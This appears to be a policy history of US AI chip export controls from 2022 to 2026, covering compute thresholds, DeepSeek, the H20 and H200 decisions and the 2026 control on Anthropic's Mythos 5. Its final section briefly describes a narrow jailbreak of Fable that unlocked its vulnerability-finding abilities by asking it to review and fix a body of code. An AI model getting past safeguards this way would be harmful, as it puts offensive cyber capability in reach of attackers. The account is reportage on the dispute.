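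Chips a little below these limits went into a second tier. Exporters had to notify the bureau 25 days before sending them to China, which gave officials time to object. A data-centre chip fell into this tier if it scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its published dense 16-bit speed is 148 trillion operations a second, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, only 32 points below the second tier. Its density is about 2.9, too low for the other test. The H20 therefore fell outside both tiers, but it kept a fast link and plenty of fast memory, which made it good at running trained models. McGuire later called the failure to restrict it an oversight.

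| Nvidia chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Restricted for China under the 2022 rule | Restricted for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

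The 2023 rule also required exporters to get a licence to send the most powerful chips to 43 more countries, by CSET's count, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. Officials would normally grant licences for most customers there but refuse them for subsidiaries of Chinese companies, such as an Alibaba data centre in Saudi Arabia. CSET noted that the bureau had never based a control on where a customer had its headquarters. Chinese companies could still legally rent restricted chips from foreign cloud providers, including American ones.

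Most of this was first-order change. Replacing one technical limit with another left the goal and the licensing system as they were. So did a simpler change in January 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the original controls to Macau. The headquarters test came closer to a second-order change, because officials now judged customers by who owned them as well as where they were. Another first-order change, in December 2024, extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Buchanan said he would have restricted it earlier and used performance density from the start.

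The 4,800 limit did not change in 2023, although the best American chip was by then far above it. The bureau did raise an older limit on whole computers, from 29 to 70 "weighted teraflops", another measure of speed. Officials still used the sliding scale for computers but were following Sullivan's new standard for AI chips.

### The AI Diffusion rule

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule governing the distribution of AI chips worldwide. It divided countries into three groups. Companies in the United States and 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained cut off. Most of the world fell in between, including India, Switzerland, Israel and some members of NATO, such as Poland.

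Each country in the middle group could import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so this quota allowed about 50,000 of them, enough for a large data centre but not for several of the biggest. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its country's quota. Small orders, of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the quota.

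Large cloud companies could apply for a trusted status that exempted them from the quotas but imposed security requirements and limits on where they could build. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power within that group and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Companies based in the middle group could apply for a more limited status, which allowed up to about 320,000 advanced chips per country over two years.

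The rule also restricted the export of some models for the first time. It covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure used in Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. Models whose weights anyone could download were exempt.

Sullivan explained his reasons for such limits on The Cognitive Revolution podcast when he discussed data centres in the Gulf. He wanted other countries to use American chips, but only with security strict enough to keep the chips from reaching China. He also thought most of the computing power behind American AI should be in the United States, so that the country would not come to depend on the Middle East for compute as it had for oil.

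The Diffusion rule was a second-order change. It added quotas, limits on where companies could build and controls on model weights, but officials still had the same goal, which was for the United States and its closest allies to keep the largest possible lead. The rule also restricted many more countries, and even friendly governments would have to ask Washington how many chips they could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before most of its requirements took effect.

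### How the rules became routine

By then the compute-race paradigm had hardened. Export officials and company lawyers could apply it every day without an opinion about AGI, much as Treasury officials had once applied Keynes's ideas. AI chips had their own code, 3A090, in the export lists, and in 2023 the bureau added matching entries to nine older categories. Chip designers calculated TPP for new products, and exporters checked customers against lists of warning signs. CSET reported that the administration expected to update the rules every year.

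The bureau also built procedures for answering questions. In a public briefing on the 2022 rule, Kendler thanked companies for sending questions in advance (*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2022). Officials published answers to common questions and consulted technical advisory committees. By the 2023 revision, they had 43 written comments to answer, covering 78 topics.

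In its replies to public comments, the bureau was much more flexible about the rule's details than about its purpose. When commenters complained that the formula was ambiguous, or that a control covered more than intended, the bureau often agreed and rewrote the text. But when one commenter wanted closer ties with China to reduce the risk of war, officials replied that they took action where China's policies ran counter to American interests. Others warned of harm to trade, and the bureau said it took such warnings into account but would not let them stop it from protecting national security. This fits Hall's account of how governments learn within a paradigm, though nobody would expect an export office to reopen the president's decision in any case.

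In October 2024 the White House extended the paradigm to other parts of the government with a national security memorandum on AI. It directed the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and civilian departments to adopt frontier models faster, and made foreign operations against American AI companies a high priority for intelligence gathering. It also called for faster permits for data centres and the power lines they need, and gave the government's AI Safety Institute a leading role in testing models. Sullivan saw it mainly as a response to slow adoption. He thought the United States led in developing AI but lagged in using it for national security. In mid-2025 he noted that the Trump administration had not discarded the memorandum.

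People who understood compute policy could now build careers on it. Buchanan estimated that the government hired more than a thousand people for AI work in 2023 and 2024. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose funders included Open Philanthropy, placed technology fellows in Congress and federal agencies. One of its founders had worked at CSET. The fellows had varied interests and did not all favour chip controls, but they increased the number of people in Washington who took powerful AI seriously. Several architects of the controls later moved to think tanks, universities or AI companies, including McGuire, who went to the Council on Foreign Relations, and they continued to argue for the controls.

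These networks crossed party lines. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Defense Panel Interim Panel Report* (2022) named advisers including Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under Obama; Nadia Schadlow, who drafted Trump's 2017 national security strategy; and Mac Thornberry, a former Republican congressman. Four days before Sullivan's speech, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2022) warned that the United States could lose its technology competition with China. Schadlow called China America's "most capable technology peer, and most threatening military rival".

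By 2024 some of the sharpest criticism came from people who wanted stricter controls. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former senior official in Trump's Commerce Department, told GZERO Media (2024) that she commended the Biden administration's effort but that Chinese companies could still get around the rules. Such criticism strengthens a paradigm because both sides accept the goal and disagree about how strict the controls should be.

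### The case for the controls

Sullivan argued that a country should not sell its main rival something the rival could use against it. The United States had not given China its jet engines or hypersonic missiles, and he saw no reason to treat the most advanced chips differently. Chips have many harmless uses, but China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces. Officials therefore doubted they could let chips go to hospitals while keeping them from weapons laboratories.

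McGuire argued that the policy was worth its cost whether or not the scaling laws held. If compute became as important as his colleagues expected, the controls would protect a huge advantage. If it did not, American companies would have lost some sales. This is a good argument for acting under uncertainty, because by the time anyone could prove the theory, China might already have the chips. But it ignores that, if compute proved less important, the United States would also have strained its alliances, invited retaliation and helped Chinese chipmakers find customers.

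He also expected the controls to work better over time. If a frontier model needs four times as much compute each year, a developer with just enough chips to match this year's leader, and no way to get more, will have a quarter of what it needs next year and a sixteenth the year after. A good Chinese model in the early years would therefore not show that the policy had failed. This reasoning is sound as long as compute requirements keep growing faster than China's supply. It also makes the policy hard to judge early, because supporters can answer any disappointing result by saying the effect is still to come.

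Many critics thought the controls would push China to build its own chip industry. Tarun Chhabra, another of the White House technology advisers, answered in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the push had come earlier. He argued that Chinese leaders could see that depending on American technology was risky once the first Trump administration acted against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. China's efforts after the Huawei ban support his claim that it already intended to build its own industry. They are weaker evidence that the controls did not help that industry grow, because Chinese chipmakers need customers as well as government support, and the 2022 rule removed many of their best foreign competitors.

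### Objections and the missing threat model

The bureau heard many of the objections during its own consultation. One commenter cited research finding that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China, so the controls would have little effect on them. Officials conceded this for some weapons but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design advanced weapons needed the best chips. Another commenter reported that the rule had significantly helped Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials. Officials acknowledged the risk and promised to watch it. A third doubted that the United States could keep the largest possible lead if it acted alone and alienated its allies.

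A deeper objection was that officials had never set out a threat model, meaning an account of who could do what harm, by what means, and how a given measure would prevent it. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo complained that officials feared China would use AGI to gain "unspecified advantages". The 2023 rule named many military uses of frontier models, including drones, missile guidance and cyberattacks, but did not explain how much better a frontier model would make them, or what the United States would gain from delaying China by a year or two.

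Labenz asked Sullivan the question directly and said he had never had a great answer to it. Sullivan said China was flooding foreign markets with subsidised goods. It had also pressed the National Basketball Association to silence a team manager who supported protesters in Hong Kong, he said, and a world that ran on Chinese AI might face similar pressure. He added that Chinese hackers had planted malicious software in American water, power and pipeline systems, and that China was carrying out perhaps the largest peacetime military build-up in history.

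These are real reasons to distrust the Chinese government, but they do not explain how advanced chips would make it more dangerous. Export controls do nothing about cheap steel or pressure on basketball teams. The hacking is more relevant, since better AI could help attackers find weaknesses faster, though the example Sullivan gave did not depend on AI. He also argued more generally that nobody can know what very powerful AI will do, so it is safer to stay ahead. That is reasonable, but officials cannot use it to decide how large a lead is enough, and under the standard he set in 2022, no lead would ever be large enough.

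Labenz also thought the purpose of the controls kept changing. As he recalled it, supporters first wanted to deny China the chips for a few advanced weapons, then to stop it from building frontier models, and by 2025 to ensure that America could run perhaps ten times as many AI agents as China. He worried that the last aim would deny ordinary Chinese people the benefits of AI and convince their leaders that America wanted to hold back the whole country. Sullivan replied that the goal had always been to keep a national security advantage, and that language models had changed his team's view of which chips mattered for it. Supporters may have been adjusting the paradigm to accommodate disappointing results, or they may have been learning what the technology could do.

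Labenz compared the controls with the American oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Sullivan noticed that people who make this comparison often also say the controls do not work, and he thought the two arguments conflicted. Both can be true, because controls could hurt China badly for a few years and then lose their effect once it made its own chips. Labenz expected something like this. He thought the controls would limit China through the period covered by the shortest AGI forecasts, but he was much less sure about a contest that lasted beyond 2030.

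The timing of AGI therefore matters more than Buchanan allowed. A government can have good reasons to keep the best chips from a rival's army even if it doesn't expect AGI. But if doing so loses it the goodwill of its allies and gives China a stronger reason to build a rival industry, the government is accepting lasting harm for a lead that may be temporary. That is much easier to justify if something decisive happens while the lead lasts.

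## 2025: DeepSeek, chip sales and the dispute over what winning means

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company backed by a hedge fund, released a language model called V3. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, it released R1, a version trained to reason through problems step by step. Americans who had been arguing about export controls for two years drew opposite conclusions from R1. Over the rest of the year the US government banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again, and then approved sales of a far more powerful one.

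### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The H800 was a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, and Nvidia could sell it in China until October 2023. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or small piece of text. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces the computing a model needs. DeepSeek saved more computing time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

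DeepSeek's engineers got around much of the problem of slow links with software that kept the chips calculating while they exchanged data. Their success supports American officials' 2023 decision to drop the link-speed test.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the company then taught V3's base model to reason. They gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, the program scored them, and the researchers compared each score with the rest of the group:

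A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is an answer's score and A is its advantage. Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, without anyone having to write out example solutions. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

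A trial version trained only in this way improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on a 2024 American mathematics contest. R1 itself, which DeepSeek let anyone download, also had other kinds of training. It came close to OpenAI's o1, one of the best reasoning models of the time, scoring slightly higher on a programming test (65.9 percent against 63.4) and slightly lower on hard science questions (71.5 against 75.7).

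A revised version of the R1 paper gives the cost of this second stage, which used 512 H800s. The cost figures in both papers are based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H800.

| Training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3, total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
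| R1, added to V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The widely quoted figure of less than $6 million was therefore an estimate of what V3's final training run would cost on rented chips. DeepSeek said that the figure left out earlier research and test runs. It also left out staff and the price of buying the chips. Meyer (2025) gave the figure as the cost of R1 in the Fortune article *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*. He compared it with what OpenAI and its peers had spent, though he added that it excluded research. Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion on 27 January as investors sold its shares.

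### Three conclusions from one model

Two days later, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. American companies could solve problems by buying more chips, while Chinese engineers had to learn to use chips efficiently. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have plenty of computing power and better methods. Until then, Chinese companies could buy chips on the black market or rent them abroad. Brookings recommended that the United States try to advance faster than China through investment and light regulation rather than try to slow China down.

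The slow links did push DeepSeek towards at least one of its inventions. But the H800 calculated as fast as the H100, and DeepSeek had thousands of them, so V3 is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers would do under a real shortage.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, concluded that the controls mattered more than ever. He wrote that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. American models from a year earlier were somewhat better than DeepSeek's V3, which he generously counted as another factor of two. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much to train as those models, and he thought DeepSeek had done no better than that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model he considered better than V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions.

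Amodei also expected companies to spend any savings on training better models. He wrote that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, he argued, America and its allies might build such AI alone and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. With the chips, China might take the lead itself by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. He therefore wanted the government to ban sales of the H20 to China as well.

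His claim that V3 was on trend depends on the fourfold figure, which he called a guess. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone cut training costs about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, the same calculation predicts a model only about 3.4 times cheaper, and DeepSeek looks more impressive. His company also competes with Chinese developers. But his main point, that cheaper training makes each chip more valuable, does not depend on the exact trend.

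David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had put in charge of AI policy, said DeepSeek had vindicated Trump's recent decision to rescind Biden's executive order on AI safety. Sacks argued that such rules held American companies back while China had nothing similar. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. According to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025), Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry but also "a positive" if the company really had found a faster and cheaper way to build models.

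Hall expected supporters of rival paradigms to lack a common test, and this dispute is a good example. Brookings judged the controls by whether China could build a strong model. Amodei judged them by whether China could get millions of chips, which no one could tell from a single model, and Sacks was not testing them.

More facts about DeepSeek would not have fully settled the dispute over export controls. Amodei cited reports that the company had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips of several types, worth about $1 billion, and thought that some of them must have been smuggled. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through middlemen in Singapore. Supporters of the controls could take this as a reason for stricter enforcement, and critics as proof that enforcement was hopeless. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argued that the policy had failed whether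 DeepSeek had managed without American chips or obtained them illegally. It omitted a third possibility that fits the V3 report better, which is that DeepSeek trained the model on American chips it had bought legally before officials closed the gap in the rule.

The example fits Hall's theory imperfectly, though, because everyone in this argument wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and disagreed mostly about which policy tools to use. Some of their claims could also be checked later. Amodei expected the gap in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres. Sam Bresnick of CSET told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent and would need another year or two to have their full effect.

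### The H20 ban and its reversal

Policy first moved in Amodei's direction. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The Commerce Department applied the same requirement to AMD's MI308 and similar chips (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). Officials worried that the H20's fast links would make it useful in supercomputers. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it no longer expected to use (Nvidia, 2025).

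R1 had strengthened the case for banning sales of the H20, a chip that was good at running models. A reasoning model writes thousands of words before it answers, and DeepSeek's training method required generating huge numbers of answers. Running models had therefore become a larger part of both training and using AI.

On 13 May the government relaxed its policy towards the rest of the world by announcing that it was rescinding the Diffusion rule, two days before companies would have had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Officials stopped enforcing it at once and promised a replacement. The same day they warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's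 AI chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models. At this point the administration still combined easier sales to friendly countries with strict limits on China.

China had meanwhile found a strong means of pressure. It controls most of the supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and electronics. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of them. Shipments fell, threatening American carmakers, electronics firms and defence suppliers, as Wccftech's *US-China Trade Deal “Signed and Sealed,” Says Lutnick* describes. In a June speech Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that China had "cornered the market" and that American industry depended on potential adversaries. That month Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu (2025) that once China delivered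 rare earths, "we'll take down our countermeasures", which included new limits on sales of chip-design software.

In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences for the H20. Lutnick gave two reasons on television. He linked the sales to an agreement on rare-earth magnets, according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025). He also said the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, *Lutnick: Seeking to Get China Developers ‘Addicted’ to US Stack*, 2025). A stack is the whole set of technologies behind an AI service, from chips to software and models. Phenomenal World attributes the decision mostly to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

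All three explanations may be true, but they have different implications. A government that sells chips to get magnets may still consider the sale a loss, but a government that wants Chinese developers to depend on American chips should want to sell them even when China offers nothing in return.

### The Action Plan and the market-share view

A week later, on 23 July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) said the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It defined winning differently from Biden's officials, who had worried about China reaching decisive AI first. The plan's introduction said the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It compared this to the space race and did not mention AGI. Later, the plan described slow adoption by large organisations as a greater obstacle than any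 shortage of models.

The plan's main new tool was export promotion. The White House said it would help companies sell friendly countries complete packages of American hardware, models and software. CNAS (2025) saw this as a marked change from Biden's reliance on restrictions. But the plan also recommended closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. According to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025), the plan suggested using features built into AI chips to check that they had not ended up in "countries of concern". Officials could consistently promote sales to allies while denying chips to adversaries. The H20 sales departed from that policy because officials used the argument for exports to justify selling chips to China.

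The argument is now usually called the market-share view, and Sacks and Huang were its leading advocates. Developers write AI software for a particular family of chips, mostly Nvidia's, and moving it to another family takes work. They argued that if Chinese developers cannot buy from Nvidia, they will write for Huawei, which will then have the customers and income it needs to improve and may eventually sell to the rest of the world. In Huang's words, "every civil model should run best on the U.S. technology stack". Lutnick added a limit, under which America would keep its three best chips and sell China the fourth best, staying just far enough ahead that the Chinese would keep buying.

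This view serves a commercial interest, but the theory behind it is also reasonable, because Chinese chipmakers do need customers. The White House could adopt it without a new export law, since officials could grant licences. The view had also spread quickly. Phenomenal World notes that when the administration asked for public comments in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest selling China leading AI hardware. By September, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, was agreeing that the most advanced chips needed controls but talking mainly about the opportunity to sell the rest.

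In a letter to Lutnick, security experts and former officials who supported the controls, some of them from Trump's first administration, called the H20 decision "a strategic misstep". China had planned to replace American chips since well before 2022, so it would probably buy them only until it had enough of its own. Amodei had argued in January that Huawei might be unable to make enough chips even for China. If he was right, Huawei was unlikely to take over foreign markets soon, and Nvidia's sales would add to China's computing power without taking many customers from Huawei.

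Lutnick's rule also resembled the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had abandoned in 2022. That approach offers Nvidia a growing market but gives up the aim of keeping the largest possible lead.

Both sides could cite China's response. Lutnick's remark about addiction, which recalled the opium trade, angered Chinese officials, and they discouraged companies from buying the H20. According to Phenomenal World, China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips a few weeks later. Beijing evidently agreed that relying on American chips was dangerous, as the market-share view implies. But that also made it unlikely to let the reliance last, as the critics had said.

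The disagreement depends heavily on how soon AI takes effect. If AI will give one country a decisive advantage within a few years, the chips China gets in those years matter more than which software its programmers are used to. But if AI spreads slowly, as electricity and the internet did, software habits and standards may matter more than a temporary lead.

### Rare earths in October, the H200 in December

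On 9 October China announced much broader controls on rare earths. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export some products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of their value. The requirement closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, under which Washington controls chips made in Taiwan. Officials in Beijing would judge case by case any applications connected with advanced chips or with AI that had potential military uses.

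Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, but on 30 October he met China's president, Xi Jinping, and they agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the licensing system it had introduced in April. To keep minerals flowing, the United States suspended for a year a rule it had issued only in September. The rule had closed a well-known gap in American export controls by extending Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones.

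This was a partial anomaly for the compute-race paradigm. Officials had expected retaliation, but they had assumed in their planning that the United States held the important choke point. In August Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that America was no longer the only power with such leverage. Supporters of the controls could answer that dependence on minerals can be ended. The Pentagon had already bought a large stake in the Mountain Pass mine in California and agreed to buy its output for ten years. They could add that trading away controls might encourage China to make the same threat again. Both points are sound, but new mines and refineries take years to build, and until then China could keep interfering with American chip policy.

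On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. In August Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 there. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and calculates as fast, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, more than three times the limit for China and nearly seven times the H20's. Trump did not allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100s and H200s to China.

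### Schmidt, Farrell and the doubts about AGI

Eric Schmidt had done more than almost anyone to spread the idea of an AI race in Washington. In early 2025 he was still writing that AI as capable as the world's top scientists would probably arrive by the end of the decade. But in August he and Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* that it was "uncertain how soon artificial general intelligence can be achieved". In the passages quoted by Programmable Mutter, they worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was alienating the public and distracting the country from the AI it already had. They thought China was much more focused on using existing technology.

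Schmidt still saw AI as a race, since his main warning was that America risked falling behind China, but he had changed his mind about what winning meant. The Action Plan had made a similar point about adoption a month earlier. Phenomenal World cited some evidence for it, a 2025 Census Bureau survey in which fewer than one in ten American companies used AI to produce goods or services.

Farrell saw Schmidt's article as a sign that the "New Washington Consensus" was "visibly crumbling". He argued that both its halves were failing, because the belief that AGI was close looked weaker and the rare-earth dispute had shown the limits of American power over supply chains. He thought Trump's erratic policies were not the only cause, since even Biden's team would have faced very hard questions by then. But he criticised the new administration for throwing away America's remaining advantages.

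Progress in 2026 has made Schmidt and Xu's claim that science had no clear path to superhuman intelligence much harder to defend than it was in August 2025. The evaluator METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), it reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem about waves that had been open since 1991.

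Farrell thought the original bet depended above all on AI that could improve itself, and there is now also some evidence that it can. In a separate assessment that November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, probably mainly because AI was helping with the research. But Google DeepMind had reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up of its own.

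Faster progress does not settle whether the first country to build very powerful AI will keep its advantage. The best openly available Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones. Schmidt's argument about adoption also still holds, because a model that can do a day's work helps an economy only if people use it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect rapid progress but still think that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. The October dispute strengthened Farrell's argument about American power, although his argument about AI has weakened.

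### Whether the goal changed

Beating China remained the government's stated goal throughout 2025, and the government mostly changed the tools it used to pursue it. Export promotion, revenue sharing and the end of the Diffusion rule were compatible with that goal. By this measure, the year brought second-order change.

The H200 decision went further. In 2022 Sullivan had ranked the size of America's lead in chips above the sales that companies would lose. In December 2025 Trump accepted a smaller lead in return for sales and a share of the revenue. Pressure over rare earths could explain the return of the H20 in July, but it explains the H200 decision less well, because the two countries had already agreed on their truce. The pressure may still have played a part, since China could let the truce lapse. The decision partly undid the narrow third-order change of 2022, but officials kept the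 ban on Blackwell chips, so they had not abandoned the old ranking altogether.

Authority over chip policy had also moved from a small group of specialists around Biden's national security adviser to Trump, Lutnick and Sacks, with Huang often present. They had a worked-out alternative in the market-share view, as Thatcher had in monetarism, but unlike her they had not yet changed the routines of the officials who carried out the policy. At the end of 2025 the limits from 2022 and 2023 were still in force, and exporters still calculated TPP and applied for licences. Trump had announced the H200 decision in a social media post, and the Commerce Department did not write it into a rule until January 2026.

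## 2026: Washington restricts American models and talks to China

In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which it had built up to keep chips from China, to take an American AI model off the market. A year earlier, Trump's officials had been removing restrictions on AI companies. On his first day back in office, Trump had scrapped Biden's AI safety order, which required developers to share information with the government. NOTUS, a Washington news site, traces the administration's change of tone to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected users. Mythos was so good at finding security flaws in software that it alarmed intelligence agencies and the cybersecurity industry.

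### The June order on model testing

Trump was due on 21 May to sign an order on testing such models, with technology executives present, but he cancelled the event. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked companies for access to their models 90 days before release. The version Trump signed on 2 June, without a ceremony, asked for access no more than 30 days before release.

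*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. Participation was voluntary, and under one clause nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a new model.

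Trump's order identified dangerous models by testing what they could do, whereas Biden's officials had used the amount of computing power that went into training. A model trained with little computing power could therefore qualify, while one trained with a lot might not. But the test covered only cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that its developer could not control, would not qualify on those grounds.

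The order's stated purpose was still American "global AI dominance". Most of its other provisions concerned defence, such as a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies would find software flaws and distribute fixes. Officials could support both the tests and the fixes without giving up the idea of a race, because China's hackers were among the people they feared.

### The control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

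A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks and other dangerous work. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards removed, and only a limited group could use it.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which of its users were American, so it shut off both versions for everyone within hours. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

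The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon's experts had found one that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more powerful version (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, by then no longer the White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. He described the result of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

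Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. Before the release, outside experts and the American and British governments had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a very broad range of requests. Anthropic thought narrow jailbreaks were probably unavoidable for any developer. It argued that if one was enough to recall a model, companies could hardly release new models.

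The two sides also disagreed about the phone calls. An official said Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns and claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A person close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said officials had given the company 90 minutes to take Fable down without providing any details.

Part of this dispute may come from two different requests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's side said only that it had never refused to fix anything, which is compatible with that report. It is harder to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was, since neither side published enough for outsiders to test it. The government left GPT-5.5 on the market, which fits Anthropic's claim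 that the flaws in the demonstration were minor. But officials worried about what else the same method might unlock in a stronger model, and the demonstration could not settle that.

The government and Anthropic were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that this feud made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

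The Commerce Department eased the control after two weeks. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of trusted partners, which Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could use it.

On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, the department withdrew the control altogether. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the control if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also announced that it would give the authorities future frontier models to test before release. It planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft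 and Google on a common severity scale for jailbreaks.

### Why officials used export law

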